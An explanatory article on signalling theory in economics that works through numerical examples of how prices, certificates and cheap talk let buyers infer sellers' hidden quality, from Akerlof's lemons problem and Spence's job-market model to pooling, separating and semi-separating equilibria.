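# Pooling and separating equilibria: when a price or bid reveals a seller's type

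## Hidden types, signals and what the buyer infers

A buyer who wants a roof repaired or a contract translated usually sees a price before seeing any of the work. The seller has a fair idea of how good the work will be, but the buyer must judge the seller from the price and perhaps a certificate or a page of description. Economists call this asymmetric information, meaning that one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other side does not. It has two basic outcomes. In a pooling equilibrium, capable and less capable sellers quote the same price, so the buyer learns nothing from it. In a separating equilibrium, they quote different prices, so the buyer can tell from the price which kind of seller quoted it.

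A seller's *type* is what it knows about itself that the buyer does not. Most of the theory needs only two types, capable and less capable. A *signal* is an observable action from which the buyer may infer the type, such as a price, a bid or a certificate. The probability the buyer assigns to the seller being capable is called the *prior* before the buyer sees the signal and the *posterior* afterwards.

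### Hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyzes the problem for used cars. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. An owner learns over time whether the car is good, but a buyer cannot tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, who keep them. The cars left on sale are then worse on average, and buyers lower what they will pay.

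Akerlof used a simple example to show that hidden quality can prevent all trade. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car of quality x at x, and that buyers value it at one and a half times x. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should change hands. But at any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars have a quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, and a car of that quality is worth three quarters of p to a buyer, which is less than the price. Above 2, every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No car is therefore sold at any price. Akerlof suggested that guarantees, brand names and professional licences arise to counteract the effects of hidden quality.

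The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, describes a milder version with only two levels of quality. In this version, the owners of high-quality goods leave the market only if they value their goods at more than the average buyer would pay for a unit picked at random.

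In a numerical example of the two-quality version, a capable seller's work is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 60 to do. A less capable seller's work is worth 40 and costs 20. The two types are equally likely, and buyers compete, so a seller receives whatever buyers expect the work to be worth. Both jobs are worth doing, since they create 40 and 20 of value over cost, respectively. If buyers could see the seller's type, they would pay 100 and 40. If they cannot, and both types are in the market, they pay the average, 70.

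Since 70 is more than 60, the capable seller can still afford to sell, and this market does not unravel as Akerlof's does. At these odds, however, the buyer pays the same price for two quite different kinds of work. More generally, a buyer who thinks the seller is capable with probability p will pay 40 + 60p. Each ten-point rise in that probability adds 6 to the price, so both types of seller have a reason to want the buyer to think better of them.

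### The signalling game

Akerlof's owners can do little except sell or not sell. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what happens when the informed side can also do something visible and costly, such as getting an education before applying for a job. Spence used "signals" for characteristics that people can change and "indices" for fixed ones. A seller's price is a signal. The year the firm opened is an index because the seller cannot change it, though it may well correlate with ability.

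Universidad Carlos III de Madrid's *Signaling Games*, a set of course notes, lists the stages in order:

1. Nature, which is the theorist's name for chance, draws the seller's type.
2. The seller learns its type and chooses a signal.
3. The buyer sees the signal but not the type, and responds.
4. Both sides receive their payoffs.

In the two-seller example, the buyer's response is a payment. The seller's payoff is that payment minus the cost of the work and of any signal. The buyer's payoff is the value of the work minus the payment. After seeing the signal, the buyer revises the probability that the seller is capable, and then responds.

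The buyer in this game knows the odds of each type, what each kind of work is worth and what it costs the seller to do, but doesn't know which type the seller is. Few real buyers know a seller's costs, such as the 60 for capable work in this example. The model is therefore more useful for showing what a price could be evidence of than for working out what a particular buyer should conclude from a particular quotation.

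The seller's best signal depends on how the buyer will read it, and how the buyer should read it depends on which sellers send it. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which each side's strategy is a best reply given its beliefs and the other side's strategy, and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*, formally defined the idea for games of several stages in which players see one another's earlier moves. Bayes' rule does not apply to a signal that no type sends in the equilibrium, so the theorist has to specify the buyer's belief about that signal separately (an *off-path belief*), and the choice can decide whether the equilibrium holds up.

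Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, distinguished pooling equilibria, where high-risk and low-risk customers buy the same policy, from separating equilibria, where they buy different ones. In a *pooling equilibrium* among sellers, all types send the same signal, so the buyer's posterior equals the prior. In a *separating equilibrium*, different types send different signals, so the buyer learns the seller's type with certainty. In *partial pooling*, often called semi-separating in textbooks, some less capable sellers imitate the capable ones and others do not. A buyer who sees the capable sellers' signal then has more reason than before to think the seller is capable, but can still be wrong.

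A single game can have several kinds of equilibrium. According to a 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, Spence's job market game has a continuum of separating equilibria, a continuum of pooling equilibria, and semi-separating equilibria. So a buyer could know every cost and probability in the market and still not know which equilibrium the sellers are playing.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far a signal should move the buyer is a matter of arithmetic, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. Odds are the probability that the seller is capable divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of one half is odds of 1 and a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

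posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the share of capable sellers who send the signal divided by the share of less capable sellers who send it.

Suppose the prior probability that a seller is capable is one half. If both types always send the signal, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 and the posterior is still 0.5. If every capable seller sends it but only one in four of the less capable ones does, the ratio is 1 divided by 0.25, which is 4. The posterior odds are then 4 to 1, and the posterior is 0.8. Counting sellers gives the same answer. Out of 200 sellers, 100 of each type, all 100 capable sellers and 25 of the others send the signal, and 100 out of 125 is 0.8. The buyer can infer that the 75 who don't send it are less capable.

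In the two-seller example, the payment rises from 70 to 88 as the posterior goes from 0.5 to 0.8. A seller who does not send the signal gets 40. Three quarters of the less capable sellers don't send it, even though doing so would raise their payment by 48, so the cost of imitation must be what deters them.

The buyer's prior matters as much as the likelihood ratio. If only one seller in five is capable, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and a certificate that capable sellers are four times as likely to send brings the buyer only to even odds. The same certificate would bring a buyer who started at even odds to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the seller is capable.

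Even a rare signal is uninformative if every type is equally likely to send it. In one version of the job market in Rasmusen's (2005) textbook chapter *Signalling*, one worker in a thousand gets a free education regardless of ability, and nobody else chooses to get one. Able workers and other workers each have a 0.001 chance of being educated, so the likelihood ratio is 1. When an employer meets an educated worker, the probability that the worker is able therefore stays at one half.

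### The ratio depends on what sellers do

The likelihood ratio depends on how two groups of sellers behave, not on the price or certificate itself. Their behavior depends partly on how they expect buyers to respond.

In Spence's numerical example, some workers (say half) produce 1 and the rest produce 2. Education doesn't change what anyone produces. Each unit of it costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without studying. A more productive worker would net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers study, so employers are right to treat education as a sign of productivity.

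Now suppose the workers, the costs and the course of study stay the same, but employers regard people without the education as an ordinary mixture and pay them 1.5, while still offering 2 to anyone with 1.5 units. The more productive workers would still net 1.25 from studying, but they can now get 1.5 without it, so nobody studies. The employers are again right about the uneducated, and their view of the educated is never tested because nobody gets the education.

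Both types of worker can also end up with the same education. Suppose employers expect 0.4 units of education from everybody, pay 1.5 to those who have it, and assume that anyone without it is a less productive worker worth 1. Less productive workers net 1.1 by studying and more productive ones net 1.3, so they all study and the likelihood ratio is 1. Spence concluded that a job can have a stable entry requirement that conveys no information.

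In Spence's model, an employer learns the ratio through a feedback loop. The employer hires people, finds out how productive they are, revises its beliefs about education, and changes the wages it offers. The next applicants respond to the new wages, and the loop repeats. An equilibrium is a set of beliefs that the resulting data do not contradict.

This works because the employer is always in the market. Spence said explicitly that his model is about applicants who appear too seldom to build a reputation for honest signalling. In many service markets, the buyer appears rarely and the seller often. A homeowner may hire a roofer twice in a lifetime, while the roofer quotes every week. The homeowner has hardly any data for estimating how often good and bad roofers quote a given price, and has to rely on other people's experience or guess. Other people's experience also goes out of date. If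 imitating the signal becomes easier, more of the less capable sellers will do it, and the ratio falls although the signal looks the same.

A buyer can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a signal because every seller they see sends it. Rasmusen warns against concluding that research is a useless signal when every job applicant has researched the company thoroughly. Perhaps only the good candidates applied, because the others knew they would have to do the research and did not think it worth the effort. Similarly, a buyer with five identical quotations sees only the sellers who quoted, but the ratio has to count the sellers of each type who stayed away.

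### Signalling and screening

In all of this the informed side moves first. When the uninformed side moves first, economists call it *screening*, and *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models* makes the same distinction. A seller who posts a price before hearing from any buyer is signalling. A buyer who offers suppliers a choice between a modest fixed fee and a larger payment that depends on results is screening, because a supplier's choice may reveal its type. Tenders have elements of both, because the buyer writes the rules and then the suppliers name their prices.

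The standard example of screening is Rothschild and Stiglitz's model of an insurance market. Customers know whether their risk of an accident is high or low, but insurers do not. Insurers can offer a choice between full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a lower one. If they set the terms correctly, high-risk customers choose full cover and low-risk customers accept partial cover for the lower premium, so each customer's choice of policy reveals their risk.

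The order of moves changes the result. Rasmusen analyses the same job market with workers moving first and with employers moving first. Half the workers produce 2 and half produce 5.5, and education costs the less able 4 and the more able about 1.45. In the signalling version, where workers choose their education first, pooling is an equilibrium in which nobody studies, employers ignore education, and everyone earns the average, 3.75. When employers announce their terms first, pooling is no longer an equilibrium, because one employer can offer 5.5 to educated workers. The more able then net about 4.05 by studying, so they leave the employer who pays everyone 3.75. No employer can do this in the signalling version, because workers have already decided whether to study by the time employers make their offers.

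Even when employers move first, the market may have no equilibrium in pure strategies, that is, none in which employers settle on definite offers. If nine workers in ten are able and education can take any level, pooling pays everyone the average wage of 5.15. The least education that keeps the less able from imitating leaves an able worker with only about 4.23, so all the workers prefer pooling. But a rival can still lure the able workers away from any employer who offers the pooled wage. Rothschild and Stiglitz found the same problem in insurance markets when few customers are high-risk.

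## How pooling hides differences and who gains from it

When both types in the two-seller example quote 70, the price equals the work's average value. The buyer learns nothing about the seller from the quote, so the buyer's estimate stays at one half, even though nobody has lied or miscalculated.

The common price moves money from capable sellers to less capable ones. A capable seller earns 70 − 60 = 10, which is 30 less than the 40 it would earn if buyers recognized it. A less capable seller earns 70 − 20 = 50, which is 30 more than the 20 it would otherwise earn and five times what the capable seller earns. The transfer happens through the buyer, who pays 30 too little for capable work and 30 too much for the rest. These errors cancel out on average, so a firm that buys hundreds of jobs a year may hardly notice them, but a homeowner who buys one roof gets either a bargain or a bad deal.

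If a share λ of sellers is capable, the pooled price is 40 + 60λ. Each capable seller loses 60(1 − λ) and each less capable one gains 60λ, so imitation is most profitable when few sellers are imitators. For example, if nine in ten sellers are capable, the price is 94, and each capable seller loses 6 while each less capable one gains 54.

### When capable sellers leave

A capable seller may put up with earning 10 instead of 40, but it won't work at a loss. It stays only if the pooled price covers its cost:

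40 + 60λ ≥ 60, so λ ≥ 1/3

This is the capable seller's *participation condition*. When a third of sellers are capable, the price is 60 and capable sellers make no profit. With a share of 0.3, the pooled price would be 58, so capable sellers leave. Buyers then know that only less capable sellers remain, and the price falls to 40.

The threshold depends on the capable seller's cost. If capable work cost 80, capable sellers would stay in the pool only if they made up at least two-thirds of it. If it cost 40 or less, they would stay whatever their share.

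Less capable sellers also lose when the pool breaks. They earn about 40 each when the share of capable sellers is just above the threshold, and 20 when it is just below. But the higher earnings in the pool attract more sellers of this type, who eventually break it. Suppose a market starts with 100 sellers of each type and lets anyone join. Each less capable newcomer lowers the price slightly for everybody. The pool lasts until there are 200 less capable sellers and 100 capable ones, and it breaks when the next less capable seller joins.

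Once the capable sellers have left, a buyer who pays 40 gets work worth 40, so no buyer overpays. The loss is the work the capable sellers would have done, each job of which would have been worth 40 more than it cost. Akerlof made the same point about dishonest trade, whose cost includes both what cheated buyers lose and the legitimate business it drives out.

With more than two types, sellers can leave in stages, because each departure lowers the average quality of those who remain, which lowers the next price. For example, a market might have five equally common grades of seller, whose work is worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to a buyer and costs the seller four fifths of that value to provide.

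| Value of the work still on offer | Price buyers pay | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 60 | The top two grades, with costs of 80 and 64 |
| 60, 40, 20 | 40 | The 60 grade, with a cost of 48 |
| 40, 20 | 30 | The 40 grade, with a cost of 32 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

All five jobs were worth doing, but only the worst one still gets done, and 56 of the 60 in possible gains are lost. At the first price, the middle grade received exactly what its work was worth, and it left only because the price fell once the sellers above it had gone. Sellers who can work out where the price is heading may leave at once rather than in stages.

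Whether a market with hidden quality unravels depends on how large the gains from trade are compared with the differences in quality. If each grade's cost were half the value of its work, the best sellers would have a cost of 50, and all five grades would stay in the market at a price of 60. Akerlof's used cars could also all sell if buyers valued each one at twice as much as its owner did, instead of one and a half times.

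Akerlof's real-world example was health insurance for older Americans, who know more about their health than insurers do. As premiums rise, the healthier customers drop out. In a 1956 survey of 2,809 families, hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65. Akerlof claimed only that such figures do not contradict the theory. They are weak evidence for it because group policies, the most common kind of medical insurance, mostly covered people with jobs, so retirement could explain much of the drop.

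### The incentive to improve

So far each seller's type has been fixed. Now suppose that, in a market with 100 sellers of each type, a less capable seller can train to become capable. Training raises the value of its work from 40 to 100 and the cost of doing that work from 20 to 60, a net gain of 20 per job. If buyers could see the improvement, the seller would earn that extra 20 and would train whenever training cost less than the gain.

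In the pool, the extra 60 of value raises the average by 60/200, or 0.30, so each of the 200 sellers gets 0.30 more. Only the newly trained seller bears the extra 40 of cost. Its earnings fall from 50 to 10.30, so it would refuse the training even if it were free.

By the same arithmetic, capable sellers have an incentive to lower their quality. A capable seller that could get away with doing the cheaper work would raise its earnings from 10 to 49.70. If all of them could do this, they all would, and the price would fall to 40. Pooling at a price of 70 can therefore last only if capable sellers cannot easily lower their quality or have some other reason not to.

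Akerlof described how the rewards for good quality go mainly to the group when buyers judge quality by a group average. He applied this to schooling, where an individual pupil gains little by studying if employers judge applicants by the group they come from.

Sellers in a pool still have an incentive to cut costs. A capable seller that reduces the cost of the same work from 60 to 50 keeps the whole 10. Pooling discourages only quality improvements that buyers cannot see before they pay.

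### Why free claims cannot separate the types

A capable seller could simply tell the buyer that it is capable. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*, meaning that they cost nothing to make, commit nobody to anything and cannot be verified. In the two-seller example, cheap talk cannot separate the types, and the proof is short:

1. Let μ(m) be the probability that the buyer assigns to the seller being capable after hearing claim m. The buyer then pays 40 + 60μ(m).
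2. A seller's earnings are this payment minus the cost of the work. The cost of the work is the same whatever the seller claims, and the claim itself is free. Both types therefore prefer whichever claim brings the highest payment.
3. Suppose that sellers use two claims in equilibrium, and that buyers find one more convincing than the other. Every seller would earn more by making the more convincing claim, so nobody would make the other. This contradicts the assumption that sellers use both.
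4. All the claims in use must therefore lead to the same belief. By Bayes' rule, the buyer's beliefs after the various claims must average out to the prior, so that common belief is the prior itself.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a version of this result for two sides trying to avoid conflict. Every type of sender wants the other side to cooperate, so free messages of reassurance reveal nothing about the sender's type.

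In *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) studied a buyer and a seller who exchange messages before the seller posts a price. Here the buyer is the one with hidden information, which is how much they value the good. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser proved that when there is a single good and the buyer's value is independent of the seller's cost, no number of rounds of messages makes either side better off.

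In one example, the good is worth $100, $50 or $10 to the buyer, and the seller charges $50 if they don't communicate. The buyer proposes to say "A" if the value is $100 or $10 and "B" if it is $50. If the buyer kept to this code, the seller's expected profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's expected gain from $2.50 to $2.70. But a buyer who values the good at $50 gains nothing by saying "B" and can expect to gain $24 by saying "A". The seller foresees this and ignores the code.

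The proof for the two-seller example assumes that all claims cost the same. Suppose instead that sellers of either type can buy a certificate for 24, and that 40 of the 100 capable sellers and 10 of the 100 less capable ones do so. Buyers pay 88 to sellers with the certificate and 64 to those without it, so every seller keeps 64 after any certificate fee. The certificate is informative, and no seller gains by switching. But this outcome requires indifferent sellers to happen to choose in the right proportions, and everyone ends up with 6 less than in the pool at 70. Spence set such ties aside and concluded that a signal distinguishes people only if it costs the more productive ones less.

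The proof also assumes that sellers lie whenever it pays. Farrell and Rabin (1996) remark in *Cheap Talk* that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. If half of the less capable sellers refused to call themselves capable, two thirds of the sellers making the claim would be telling the truth, and buyers would pay every seller who made it 80. The honest less capable sellers would get 40, half of what they could get by lying.

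### When talk does inform

Talk can be informative if some sellers would rather not be thought capable. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a firm called Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and wants to give an applicant, Sally, the one that suits her ability. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and Rayco believes her. If she prefers the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, Rayco can't learn her ability from what she says.

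Between these extremes, vague claims can be credible when precise ones are not. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic analysis. Suppose ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a seller wants the buyer to overestimate its ability by 5 points, but no more, because a buyer who overestimated it further would give it work it could not handle. Exact claims would not be credible, since a seller with an ability of 60 would say 65, buyers would learn to discount the claim, and the seller would exaggerate further.

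But sellers can credibly say whether their ability is below or above 40. The buyer then estimates 20 or 70, the middle of each range. A seller at 40 would like an estimate of 45, which is equally far from 20 and 70. A seller at 30 would like 35, so it would rather be taken for a 20 than a 70, and it tells the truth. Sellers can also credibly divide the scale into three ranges, with divisions at about 13 and 47, but not into four. If they wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no informative claim would be credible. Sobel and Crawford showed that equilibria in their model always divide the scale into ranges like this, and that talk is, in a certain sense, more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

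Talk can also inform the buyer when the seller's interests do not depend on the truth, provided that the seller's income does not rise steadily with the buyer's belief. According to *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020), such a seller gains credibility by making its self-serving information less precise. The paper's leading example can describe a contractor who earns a commission of 1 on a repair and 2 on a replacement. The client is equally likely to need either. The right job is worth 4 to the client, the wrong one 0, and doing nothing 3. Without advice, the client does nothing. If the client trusted every recommendation, the contractor would always recommend a replacement.

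In one equilibrium, the contractor recommends a replacement whenever the client needs one, and also in a third of the cases where a repair would do. The recommendation is then right three times in four, which makes it worth 3 to the client, the same as doing nothing. The client accepts it half the time and always accepts advice to repair, so the contractor expects a commission of 1 from either recommendation. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023), in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, found that when there are two possible states of the world, as here, the seller's best outcome persists under many small changes in the seller's preferences, but no outcome that needs communication persists under all of them.

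A seller who always wants the sale can still give the buyer useful information if the buyer can check something. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, modelled a buyer who has time to inspect only one attribute of a product. Suppose a translation has two attributes, terminology and style, and each is good half the time, independently of the other. At the price asked, the buyer accepts the work only if the attribute they check is good. A buyer who picks an attribute at random accepts half the time. If the translator points to the better one, the buyer accepts three quarters of the time, which is how often at least one attribute is good. The translator therefore has no reason to point to the worse one, and the buyer can use the advice to decide which attribute to check.

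A public record can also make a seller's claims credible. In *Communication, Feedbacks and Repeated Moral Hazard with Short-lived Buyers*, Jullien and Park (2020) analyzed sellers who observe the quality of each item and describe it before the sale. If these descriptions become part of the seller's track record and buyers trust them, the price can reflect the quality of each item. The seller then receives an immediate reward for its effort, which it would not receive under pooling.

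Field evidence suggests that free messages can sort people when their interests partly align. In a labor-market experiment described in *Sorting through Cheap Talk*, Horton, Johari and Kircher (2021) asked all employers about their willingness to pay for more experienced workers, but showed job-seekers only some employers' answers. Job-seekers who saw the answers applied to employers that suited them and adjusted their wage bids, and measures of match quality rose. Employers have a reason to answer truthfully, because overstating their willingness to pay risks attracting higher bids. A less capable seller in the two-seller example has no such reason, because being thought capable brings it a higher payment.

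### When pooling does little harm

While both types stay in the market, the pool in the two-seller example wastes nothing. Sellers earn an average of 30, just as they would if buyers knew their types. Rasmusen makes the same point about a job market in which employers would give everyone the same task anyway. Information about talent then changes what each worker is paid but not how much they produce, so any money spent on revealing it is a loss to the group, although a capable worker may still gain by spending it. Autor, in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, concludes more broadly that a free market can produce too much information, because disclosing it may cost more than it is worth to society.

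Pooling matters least when the types are nearly alike. If a capable seller's work were worth 100 and a less capable seller's 94, with equal numbers of each, the pooled price would be 97 and the buyer would overpay or underpay by only 3. A capable seller would gain only 3 by proving its type, so it would pay at most 3 for a certificate.

Pooling wastes resources if it leads sellers to do work that costs more than it is worth. Suppose that capable work is worth 100 and costs 40, while less capable work is worth 10 and costs 20. With equal numbers of each, the pooled price is 55 and both types sell. The less capable seller earns 35 per job, even though each job costs 10 more than it is worth.

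## What makes imitation unprofitable

At the pooled price of 70, a less capable seller gains 30 by passing for average, at no cost. The types can separate only if passing for capable costs a less capable seller at least as much as it brings in. A capable seller must also be able to afford whatever distinguishes it from less capable ones.

### The conditions in general form

Suppose buyers pay *H* to a seller who sends a certain signal and *L* to one who does not. Sending the signal costs *a* for a capable seller and *b* for a less capable one. Doing the work costs them *c* and *d*, respectively.

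A less capable seller must not gain by sending the signal. This is its *incentive-compatibility condition*:

L − d ≥ H − b − d, so b ≥ H − L

A capable seller has an incentive-compatibility condition too, which is that it must not gain by leaving the signal out:

H − a − c ≥ L − c, so a ≤ H − L

Its participation condition now has to cover the cost of the signal as well:

H − a − c ≥ 0, so a ≤ H − c

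The cost of the work cancels out of both incentive-compatibility conditions because a seller does the same work at the same cost whatever buyers think of it. Both conditions therefore depend only on how the cost of the signal compares with the premium, H − L.

In the two-seller example the premium is 100 − 40 = 60, so the signal must cost a less capable seller at least 60. It can cost a capable seller at most 40. Incentive compatibility alone would allow 60, but a capable seller that skipped the signal would have to sell work costing 60 for a price of 40, and it would rather not sell at all. (A less capable seller also has to be willing to sell, and it is, since 40 covers its cost of 20.)

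*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) combines the two incentive-compatibility conditions for a job market into one inequality, which requires the wage gap to lie between the signal's cost to a more able worker and its cost to a less able one. A pooling equilibrium also exists under this inequality, so the conditions make separation possible but do not guarantee it.

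A signal that separates the types at one premium can fail at a larger one. In Rasmusen's job market model, education costs less able workers 4, which is enough to deter them when able workers produce 5.5. If able workers produced 12, the less able would net 8 by studying and 2 by not studying, so no separating equilibrium would exist. Buyers with the most to lose from a wrong choice often pay the largest premiums, so they need the signals that are hardest to imitate.

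### A certificate that costs only imitators

Suppose sellers can get a certificate by passing a practical test. A capable seller passes at no extra cost, but a less capable one has to pay a stand-in k to take the test. Every capable seller therefore gets the certificate, so buyers infer that a seller without one is less capable and pay 40.

The certificate separates the types if the stand-in's cost, k, is 60 or more. A seller with the certificate receives 100 instead of 40, so an imitator would gain 60 in revenue but spend at least that much on the stand-in.

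If k is 30 or less, every seller gets the certificate, so buyers learn nothing from it and pay 70. A less capable seller then nets 70 − k, which is at least the 40 it would get without the certificate.

Between 30 and 60, neither outcome can last. Take k = 48. If no less capable seller imitated, the certificate would bring in an extra 60, and some would start. If they all imitated, it would bring in only an extra 30, and some would stop. The market settles where imitating gains exactly what it costs. Writing μ for the buyer's posterior:

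40 + 60μ − k = 40, so μ = k/60

At k = 48 the posterior is 0.8. With equal numbers of each type, the posterior is 1/(1 + m) when a share m of low-type sellers imitate, so m = 60/k − 1, which is one in four here. The cost of 48 keeps the other three quarters from imitating. The earlier illustration of Bayes' rule used the same figures.

| Cost of imitation, k | Less capable sellers who imitate | Buyer's posterior | Price with certificate | Capable seller earns | Less capable seller earns |
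|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | All | 0.5 | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| 30 | All | 0.5 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 40 | Half | 0.67 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 48 | One in four | 0.8 | 88 | 28 | 20 |
| 60 | None | 1 | 100 | 40 | 20 |

Making the test a little harder to cheat can be worse than leaving it alone. Raising k from 20 to 30 costs each less capable seller 10 and benefits nobody else, because they all still cheat and pay more to do it. Spending on stand-ins peaks at k = 30. Beyond that point, each unit of k goes to the capable sellers, and at 60 nobody hires a stand-in.

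Everyone gets the certificate as long as the capable sellers stay in the market and k is at most 60λ, where λ is the share of sellers who are capable. If nine sellers in ten are capable, k can be as high as 54. The limit rises with λ because the certificate is worth more to an incapable seller when more of its holders are capable. Full separation requires k to reach 60, whatever the value of λ.

In the partly pooled range, the posterior of k/60 does not depend on λ. If only one seller in five is capable and k is 48, one in sixteen of the less capable sellers imitates instead of one in four, and the posterior is again 0.8. A buyer who knew what cheating cost could therefore judge the certificate without knowing how common capable sellers are. The prior mattered in the earlier example because the likelihood ratio was fixed at four, whereas here the number of imitators adjusts.

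A certificate can keep capable sellers in the market even if some less capable sellers imitate it. With one capable seller in five, the pooled price would be 52, which is below capable sellers' cost of 60, so they would leave. If imitation costs 24, three in eight of the less capable sellers imitate, the posterior probability that a certified seller is capable is 0.4, and certified sellers receive 64. Capable sellers then earn 4 and stay, although more than half of the certificates are fraudulent.

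### Single crossing

Many signals come in amounts, such as years of training or months of guarantee. A buyer can ask for enough of the signal to make imitation unprofitable, if each extra unit costs capable sellers less than it costs other sellers. Economists call this cost difference *single crossing* because a curve of the signal and price combinations that one type of seller finds equally good crosses the other type's curve only once.

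*Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) illustrates the single-crossing property with a used car sold with a guarantee of up to four months. If the owner of a worse car is willing to accept a longer guarantee in return for a higher price, the owner of a better car must strictly prefer that trade. In any equilibrium, owners of better cars therefore offer guarantees at least as long as those offered by owners of worse cars. Different types can still pool, but if the best and worst offer the same guarantee, every type in between must offer it too. Kreps and Sobel mention litigation as a setting where the property is not a natural assumption.

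Spence's single-crossing condition, that a signal must cost abler people less, is necessary for separation but not sufficient. In the two-seller example, the buyer has to require enough training to cost a less capable seller 60 in order to deter imitation. If the training costs capable sellers half as much, they spend 30 and earn 10, the same as in the pool. If it costs them three quarters as much, they would have to spend 45, more than the 40 they can earn before training costs, so they leave. The single-crossing condition holds in both cases. Separation is possible only if the training costs a capable seller at most two thirds of what it costs a less capable one, and the capable seller prefers separation to the pool only if the training costs them less than half as much.

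Riley (2001), in *Silver Signals*, drew a similar conclusion about markets in which buyers make the first offers. Single crossing alone does not guarantee an equilibrium there, and the types' preferences must also differ sufficiently.

### Honest sellers need not pay much

A costly signal is credible because imitating it would cost an imitator more than they would gain. People often say that buyers trust a seller who has spent a lot, but the amount an honest seller spends does not by itself make the signal credible.

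When k is 60 or more, capable sellers pay nothing for the certificate and less capable ones don't buy it, so the buyer learns each seller's type with certainty. If the certificate instead costs every seller 8, both types buy it, because going without would mark them as less capable. Capable sellers then pay 8 for a certificate from which the buyer learns nothing about their type.

The honest seller's cost could even be negative. If preparing for the test taught capable sellers a trick that saved them 5 a job, they would take the test for that reason alone, and the certificate would separate the types just as well. Rasmusen makes this point about education and calls such signalling nonstrategic, because the able workers would have studied anyway.

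Signaling more than is needed to deter imitators adds no credibility. In Rasmusen's version, where workers produce 2 or 5.5 and can choose any amount of education, every requirement from 0.875 to about 2.41 units can separate the two types. The employer learns the same thing at either end of that range, but an able worker nets about 4.23 at the bottom and 2 at the top, where education uses up the entire gain from being recognized.

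Biologists have argued for decades over Amotz Zahavi's *handicap principle*, which mistakenly holds that a peacock's train is an honest sign of quality because it is costly to produce. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* recounts that the idea remained contested until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he took to confirm it. But *The Handicap Principle*, a critical review, objects that Grafen's equations predict only marginal costs, the cost of signalling a little more. The positive total cost came from a separate assumption that the worst signallers have no signalling cost.

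*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) derives the general form of the cost functions that keep signals honest in a broad class of models. One term, the honest signaller's cost in equilibrium, can take any value, including zero or less, without affecting whether honesty is stable. Stability depends on the terms that describe what happens when a signaller departs from the honest signal.

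A signal can separate sellers even if it costs them all the same, as long as only capable sellers gain more from it than it costs. Suppose a certificate costs every seller 30 and brings in harder jobs that pay 60 more. A capable seller does these jobs at no extra cost and comes out 30 ahead. A less capable seller needs 40 of extra labor to do them, so it gains only 20 from the jobs and loses 10 after paying for the certificate.

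### Many types

Real sellers are rarely just capable or less capable. Suppose that a seller's output, θ (theta), can be anything from 1 to 2, that buyers pay whatever they believe the output to be, and that s units of a signal cost the seller s/θ. Leave aside the cost of the work. A separating schedule s(θ) gives each level of output its own amount of signal, and the incentive conditions determine it:

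1. A seller with output θ can send the signal meant for any other output t. Buyers then pay t, and the seller nets t − s(t)/θ.
2. Pretending to be slightly better raises the payment by 1 for each unit of t and raises the cost of the signal by s′(t)/θ, where s′ is the slope of the schedule.
3. Honesty is best only if these two effects balance at t = θ, which requires s′(θ) = θ.
4. The schedules with this slope are θ²/2 plus a constant.
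5. The lowest type sends no signal. Buyers who recognize it already think as badly of it as they can, so anything it spent would be wasted. Therefore s(1) = 0 and the constant is −1/2.

The schedule is:

s(θ) = (θ² − 1)/2

Under this schedule, a seller with true output θ that claims slightly more than t gains a net 1 − t/θ per unit of extra output claimed. This gain is positive when t is below θ and negative when t is above it, so every seller does best by signaling its true output. For example, a seller with an output of 1.5 sends 0.625 units at a cost of 0.42 and nets 1.08. If it imitated the best seller, it would send 1.5 units at a cost of 1, collect 2 and net only 1.

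A range of signals can separate two types, but only one schedule of signals can separate a continuum of types, because if any seller signalled less than the schedule requires, sellers of slightly lower type would imitate that seller.

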